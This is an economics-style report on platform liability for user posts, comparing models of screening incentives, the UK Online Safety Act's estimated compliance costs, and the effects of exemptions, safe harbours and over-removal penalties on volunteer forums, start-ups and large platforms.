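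Stricter liability gives platforms a reason to invest in detection tools, but it discourages some new services by making them less profitable. It can also affect investment by other firms. Madio, Lefouili and Jeon study a marketplace that removes imitations of branded goods. Fewer imitations should give brand owners more reason to develop new products, but they may develop fewer products if the marketplace raises its commission to pay for the screening.

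Liability could help an established platform by keeping competitors out. Suppose a newcomer expects to make £200,000 a year, but a new rule would cost it £250,000 a year, so it never launches. The established platform pays £2 million to comply but keeps £3 million of profit that the newcomer would have taken, which leaves it £1 million ahead. Established platforms also have years of user data for training their software. Lefouili and Madio mention that small platforms have an advantage too, because they often have too little money to be worth suing.

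Stricter liability also encourages over-removal in grey areas, since a wrongful removal costs the platform almost nothing. Spier and Van Loo give an example in which a post harms other people by 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. The benefits total 45, which exceeds the harm, so the post should stay up. A platform liable for the full harm of 40 will remove it, because it earns only 30. If damages equal the harm minus the users' benefit, or 25, the platform will keep it.

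Sites that earn nothing are the most likely to delete beneficial posts if they have to pay for the full harm those posts cause. Suppose a forum post harms someone by 10 and benefits readers by 30. A commercial platform that earns 12 from the post would keep it, but a volunteer forum with no revenue would delete it. Subtracting the readers' benefit from the damages would solve the problem in theory, but a court would have to put a price on that benefit.

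### When liability improves screening

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, use a mathematical model to find when liability improves a platform's screening. The platform connects users with harmful and safe businesses, charges both the same fee, and can't tell them apart without paying to screen them. More screening catches more of the harmful businesses, but each additional one costs more to catch.

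Here is an example with invented numbers. A scam advertiser gains $15 each time it reaches a user and has a 20% chance of causing $100 of harm. An honest advertiser gains $10 and has a 2% chance of causing the same harm. Victims can't recover anything from the scammers, who have no money. The platform charges $10, the most that honest advertisers will pay. A higher fee would drive away the honest advertisers first and leave the scammers.

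| Platform's liability for each $100 of harm | Expected payment per scam contact | Platform's profit per scam contact | Amount of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10 | None |
| $50 | $10 | $0 | None |
| $75 | $15 | −$5 | The best amount for society |
| $100 | $20 | −$10 | Too much |

The best level of liability is $75 because the platform then loses $5 on each scam contact, which equals the cost to society ($20 of expected harm minus the scammer's $15 gain). At $100, the platform loses $10 per contact and spends too much on screening. Counting a scammer's gain as a benefit to society is standard in this kind of economics but debatable, and without it the case for full liability would be stronger.

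If scammers could pay for all the harm they cause, the platform wouldn't need to be liable. If they could pay for enough of it that access became worth less to them than to honest advertisers, the platform could drive them out by charging a higher fee. The platform might have to be liable before it would charge that fee, but it wouldn't need detection software to do so.

The basic model assumes that:

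- there is only one platform;
- users join despite the risk and can't refuse individual contacts;
- everyone can see how much the platform screens;
- screening never blocks a safe business;
- lawsuits cost nothing;
- the platform always makes a profit.

Hua and Spier relax several of these assumptions. If screening sometimes blocks safe businesses, the platform loses their fees and has less reason to screen, so the best level of liability is at least as high as before. Competition between platforms can lower that level. The cost of lawsuits can raise or lower it, and may be a reason to have no liability. Liability is less useful on a shopping site, where buyers can refuse to buy. If buyers can see how much the site screens and take all the harm into account, liability isn't needed.

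The last assumption listed, that the platform always makes a profit, matters most for small firms. A model that assumes this can show how liability changes a platform's behaviour, but not which platforms would close. The model also includes no fixed cost of compliance. The same liability rule could therefore improve screening at a large platform, as Hua and Spier argue, and put a small one out of business, as Cato argues.

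### Why a platform might not want better software

Cheap software doesn't help if a platform has a reason to use a bad version. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models a single platform whose users range from moderate to extreme. More extreme users get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform sets a limit on how extreme posts can be. Its software is meant to remove everything beyond that limit, but it misses some of those posts and deletes some permitted ones.

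An advertising-funded platform may prefer this imperfect software even if perfect software is free. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have 700 moderate users and no extreme ones with perfect software, but 650 moderate and 100 extreme users with imperfect software. If each user brings in $20 of advertising, it earns $14,000 with perfect software and $15,000 with imperfect software. A subscription platform would prefer the perfect software, because people will pay more for a cleaner service. If it could charge $10 with perfect software but only $8 with imperfect software, it would earn $7,000 with perfect software and $6,000 with imperfect software. Liu and colleagues prove the general result, though for the advertising-funded platform it holds only when having a post removed bothers users fairly little.

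The model assumes that advertisers pay the same for every user, whatever appears next to their advertisements. Many advertisers do care what appears there, which would make better software more valuable. The model also assumes that users see everything on the platform and that the platform isn't liable for any of it. If platforms could owe damages for each post the software missed, imperfect software would be somewhat less attractive to them. The result therefore supports Spier and Van Loo's view that platforms won't always use good tools voluntarily, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

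### What the UK expected compliance to cost

The UK government estimated that the draft Online Safety Bill would cost £1,689.4 million over ten years, including £1,271.5 million (75%) for content moderation. For the final law, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) raised the estimate to £2,970 million, with a range of £2,160 million to £3,850 million. Extra moderation accounted for £1,340 million to £2,500 million. Businesses would also pay £539 million in fees to fund the regulator, but only £13 million to £43 million for risk assessments.

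RPC's *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), a review by the committee that checks the government's cost estimates, puts the central figure for moderation at £1.9 billion, or 64% of the total. The new total includes £170 million in costs to the justice system, nearly all of which the estimate two years earlier had left out, so moderation's lower share doesn't mean that it had become cheaper.

The government expected the law to cover 25,100 platforms, with large and medium-sized businesses paying about 94% of the costs. Small and micro businesses would therefore pay about £168 million of the £2.8 billion cost to business over ten years. If they run four-fifths of the platforms, they would pay an average of about £840 a year per platform.

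The average combines sites that have to do almost nothing with sites that have several serious risks. For a small service in the second group, Ofcom estimates that just three of the recommended tasks would cost £15,000 to £30,000. A share of the national total is also a poor measure of what a firm can afford. An £840 bill would take more than a quarter of the income of a forum that raises £3,000 a year in donations, while a large platform could pay millions without much difficulty.

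The RPC judged the government's analysis of small firms to be strong, but wanted more on how these firms would cope with limited resources for compliance. It also called the total cost estimate only indicative, because much of it depended on rules that Ofcom and ministers had yet to write.

### Closures and legal risk

A service can close because of legal risk even if it has no trouble moderating its posts. To separate the two problems, one can ask whether the service would have stayed open if moderation had been free and accurate.

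Music companies sued the video site Veoh over users' uploads, and it went bankrupt even though the courts found that US copyright law protected it. The Cato Institute uses the case to argue that defending a lawsuit can cost too much even for a company that wins. But Veoh is only one company, and competition from YouTube may also have contributed to its bankruptcy.

Engine, a group that represents US start-ups, has estimated that getting a lawsuit over user content dismissed early costs $15,000 to $80,000. If the two sides have to exchange evidence, the cost can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of Section 230's value to a start-up therefore comes from ending cases early. Under a rule based on reasonable care, a start-up could lose this advantage even if it won every case, because a court would need evidence about how it moderated.

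In the UK, Dee Kitchen announced in December 2024 that the cycling forum LFGSS and hundreds of other small forums on the same system would close before the Online Safety Act's duties began. Kitchen expected legal compliance to cost tens of thousands of pounds, while LFGSS received a few hundred pounds a month in donations. Kitchen also feared personal liability, and that banned users would use the law for revenge. Free moderation software wouldn't have removed these concerns, because none of them was about the cost of reading posts. The Hamster Forum, a site for pet owners, also shut in 2025, saying it couldn't meet the law's requirements. It pointed its members to Instagram, the kind of shift towards large platforms that Cato predicted.

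Kitchen's estimate was far above the government's, which works out at about £500 to £1,700 per platform over ten years for risk assessments. Kitchen may have overestimated the work, or the government may have underestimated it for forums with several kinds of risk. Either way, the fear was enough to prompt the announcement, so clearer guidance might have saved some forums at very little cost.

Legal risk can also make a platform remove a whole category of content. After the United States removed immunity for some sex trafficking claims in 2018, some platforms deleted all related sexual content, both legal and illegal. Better software could have helped a little by separating the two, but deleting everything was safer.

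A few announcements can't show how many services closed because of a law. Small forums often close for other reasons, and owners who quietly comply rarely make the news. A better test would be to follow a random sample of small services, starting before the law takes effect, and compare them with similar services it doesn't cover.

### A forum, a start-up and a large platform

The three services below are invented. Each has one post a day for every five users, and users report 1% of posts. The calculations use the earlier figures of 30 seconds and 25p per human review and 1p per language-model decision, with reviewers checking 2% of posts after the model has judged them. Fixed software costs are £7,650 a year for the forum, £7,650 to £152,550 for the start-up and an assumed £20 million for the large platform, which needs more languages and more testing.

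| | Volunteer forum | Start-up | Large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 500,000 | 100 million |
| Posts per day | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Reported posts per day | 10 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Reviewers on duty to check reports | 5 minutes of one person's time | 1–2 | About 290 |
| Reviewers on duty to check every post | 1–2 | About 140 | About 29,000 |
| Yearly cost of software and reviewers to check every post | £13,000 | £555,000–£700,000 | £130 million |
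| The same cost per user | £2.60 | £1.10–£1.40 | £1.30 |
| Assumed yearly income | £3,000 | £500,000 | £2 billion |

The forum pays about twice as much per user as the start-up and the large platform, which pay about the same. Most of the disadvantage from fixed costs disappears by 500,000 users. The start-up's main problem is that it earns £1 per user, while the large platform earns £20. Checking every post would cost the start-up more than its whole income, but it would cost the large platform only 6.5% of its income.

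**The volunteer forum** can handle reports, notices and explanations by hand. Ten volunteers who each give five hours a week could read about 85% of all posts. They could also remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours if one of them checked reports daily. If the forum allows images and is at risk of hosting abuse material, it may need to buy access to a hash list, which starts at £1,000 a year. Turning off image uploads would avoid most of that cost. The first duty the forum fails is a deadline of a few hours that applies at any time of day, because a year of round-the-clock cover would cost more than 60 years of donations.

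**The start-up** can check its reports by hand for about £91,000 a year, and the same small team can deal with most notices and complaints. If it hosts many images, it has to buy hash matching even where the law doesn't require it, because nobody can recognise thousands of known images by eye. The first duty it can't meet is finding new illegal material in everything users post. A cheaper version, in which a simple classifier sends 10% of posts to a language model and reviewers see 0.5%, would cost £90,000 to £235,000 but would miss violations that the classifier scored too low. The start-up can therefore afford to meet a duty to make reasonable efforts, but not a duty to check everything thoroughly.

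**The large platform** could check its reports by hand for about £18 million a year, but it has to buy or build software for everything else. It can also pay for hash matching, night shifts and a complaints team. Accuracy is the first duty it fails. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as on Twitter, and its software and reviewers find 95% of them, it still misses 2,900 hateful posts a day. Money helps less with accuracy, especially in languages where it can find few reviewers.

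Suppose all three services face strict liability, each misses 5% of hateful posts, and one in every 1,000 missed posts leads to a claim that costs £50,000 in damages and legal fees.

| | Volunteer forum | Start-up | Large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | One every 19 years | 5 a year | About 1,060 a year |
| Average cost per year | £2,650 | £265,000 | £53 million |
| Average cost per user | 53p | 53p | 53p |
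| Share of income | 88% | 53% | 2.6% |

The average cost per user is the same for all three because claims rise with the number of posts. Damages therefore aren't a fixed cost, which weakens the simple version of the argument about fixed costs. The large platform has an advantage because it earns more per user and can predict its bill. The forum will probably go many years without a claim, but a single one would cost it nearly 17 years of donations. Insurance could turn that risk into a regular payment, but the premium would take nearly all of the forum's income.

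### Exempting small firms

An exemption for small services, the remedy lawmakers choose most often, would spare the forum, but the law would have to define "small". Cato points out that Reddit had 430 million monthly users but only about 350 employees, and that Wikipedia is a non-profit with few staff and a huge audience. Whether either counts as small would depend on whether the law measures staff or users.

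A sharp threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a start-up at high risk of hosting abuse images has 690,000 UK users, and hash matching becomes compulsory at 700,000. Ofcom estimates that running the system would cost a service of that size at least £33,000 a year. If each user brings in £1, the next 20,000 users would add only £20,000. The start-up would do better to stop growing, unless it expected to get much bigger. Duties that increase gradually would reduce this problem.

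The strongest objection to size exemptions is that a small service can host very severe harm, and offenders can move to exempt services. This objection led Ofcom to drop its threshold for file-sharing services. Lefouili and Madio warn that offenders moving to small services could even help the large platforms, because users who think small services are dangerous will avoid them. Illegal material on a small service may reach fewer people, which somewhat limits the harm from propaganda but does very little for a child whose abuse someone has filmed.

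Market pressure works especially badly when the harm falls almost entirely on people who don't use the service. Members of a small extremist forum might be happy with its posts, so the owner wouldn't lose users by leaving threats against outsiders online.

Damages may not work either. If a site's owner has £2,000 and can hide abroad, a £1 million judgment isn't much more frightening than a £10,000 one. GirlsDoPorn sent money offshore, declared bankruptcy and was largely unable to pay the $12.8 million that a court awarded to 22 women. For services like this, the UK law includes measures that disrupt the business by involving internet and payment providers. But the threat of damages can frighten the owner of a well-meaning forum into closing it, even if nobody sues.

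It therefore makes more sense to exempt small services from particular duties than from the whole law. The volunteer forum could skip performance targets and detailed yearly reports, but would still have to remove an abuse image when someone reports it. A file-sharing site with a serious abuse problem would have to match hashes whatever its size. The regulator would need to judge each service's risk, which takes more work than counting users, and a dishonest owner could understate that risk.

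### Shared tools

Small platforms can already use some tools built by others, such as hash lists. Lefouili and Madio suggest exempting large platforms from some extra duties if they share their detection technology or anonymised data with smaller rivals. Platforms can also buy detection tools, as Facebook, SoundCloud and Twitch do with Audible Magic's software for recognising copyrighted music.

Classifiers are harder to share than hash lists because they may not suit another platform's rules and users. A large platform also has little reason to give rivals its best tools unless the exemption is worth more to it than the advantage those tools provide. If it isn't, the platform could share an old version and keep the better one.

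Free software would save the forum its £7,650 fixed cost, but the remaining £5,475 would still be more than its income. Free software would save the start-up at most £152,550 of the £700,000, and neither business would save anything on lawyers.

### Safe harbours for approved measures

A safe harbour protects a platform from liability if it follows a list of approved measures, as Ofcom's codes do for the UK's safety duties. It replaces an unpredictable legal bill with a cost the platform can plan for. This probably helps the start-up most, because the start-up can show investors what compliance will cost. The forum benefits only if the list is short, because it can't afford a £5,000 package of measures, even one that would protect it from a £50,000 claim.

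The main drawback of the list is that platforms may do only what it requires. Hua and Spier doubt that regulators can set uniform standards when platforms differ so much and technology changes so quickly. They prefer liability because it makes platforms use what they know about their own risks. This seems right for a company with thousands of engineers, but a volunteer without technical knowledge needs instructions and will probably do better with a list.

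Safe harbours can also end disputes earlier than a general duty of reasonable care. Spier and Van Loo note that a rule about care produces fewer lawsuits than strict liability, but more complicated ones. A single complicated case could ruin a small firm. If a safe harbour's approved measures are specific, such as checking reports every day, the firm can prove that it took them and ask the court to dismiss the case early.

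### Penalties for removing too much

None of these remedies gives a platform a reason to keep lawful posts up. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of being illegal, and leaving it up would cost the platform £100 if it is. The expected cost of leaving it up is £5, so a platform that earns only a penny from the post will delete it, even though it is probably lawful. A penalty for wrongful removal would have to be at least £5.25 to change that decision, because the platform would have a 95% chance of paying it.

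Penalties like these would work reasonably well for the large platform, which can estimate both kinds of error and adjust its thresholds. But they would expose a small service to a second kind of lawsuit. The forum's volunteers could be sued by the person a post insults for leaving it up, or by the person who wrote it for taking it down. Their safest choice would be to close the comments entirely.

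Spier and Van Loo suggest procedural rules instead, such as telling users about a removal and letting them appeal, much as the EU already requires of larger platforms. The forum could comply by answering a few messages a week. The large platform would need hundreds of people to handle its appeals, but it could afford them. Lawmakers could also curb abuse of the reporting system. The EU's proposal for the Digital Services Act included a duty to stop processing notices from anyone who often sends obviously unfounded ones. This would help a volunteer forum deal with the revenge complaints Kitchen feared.
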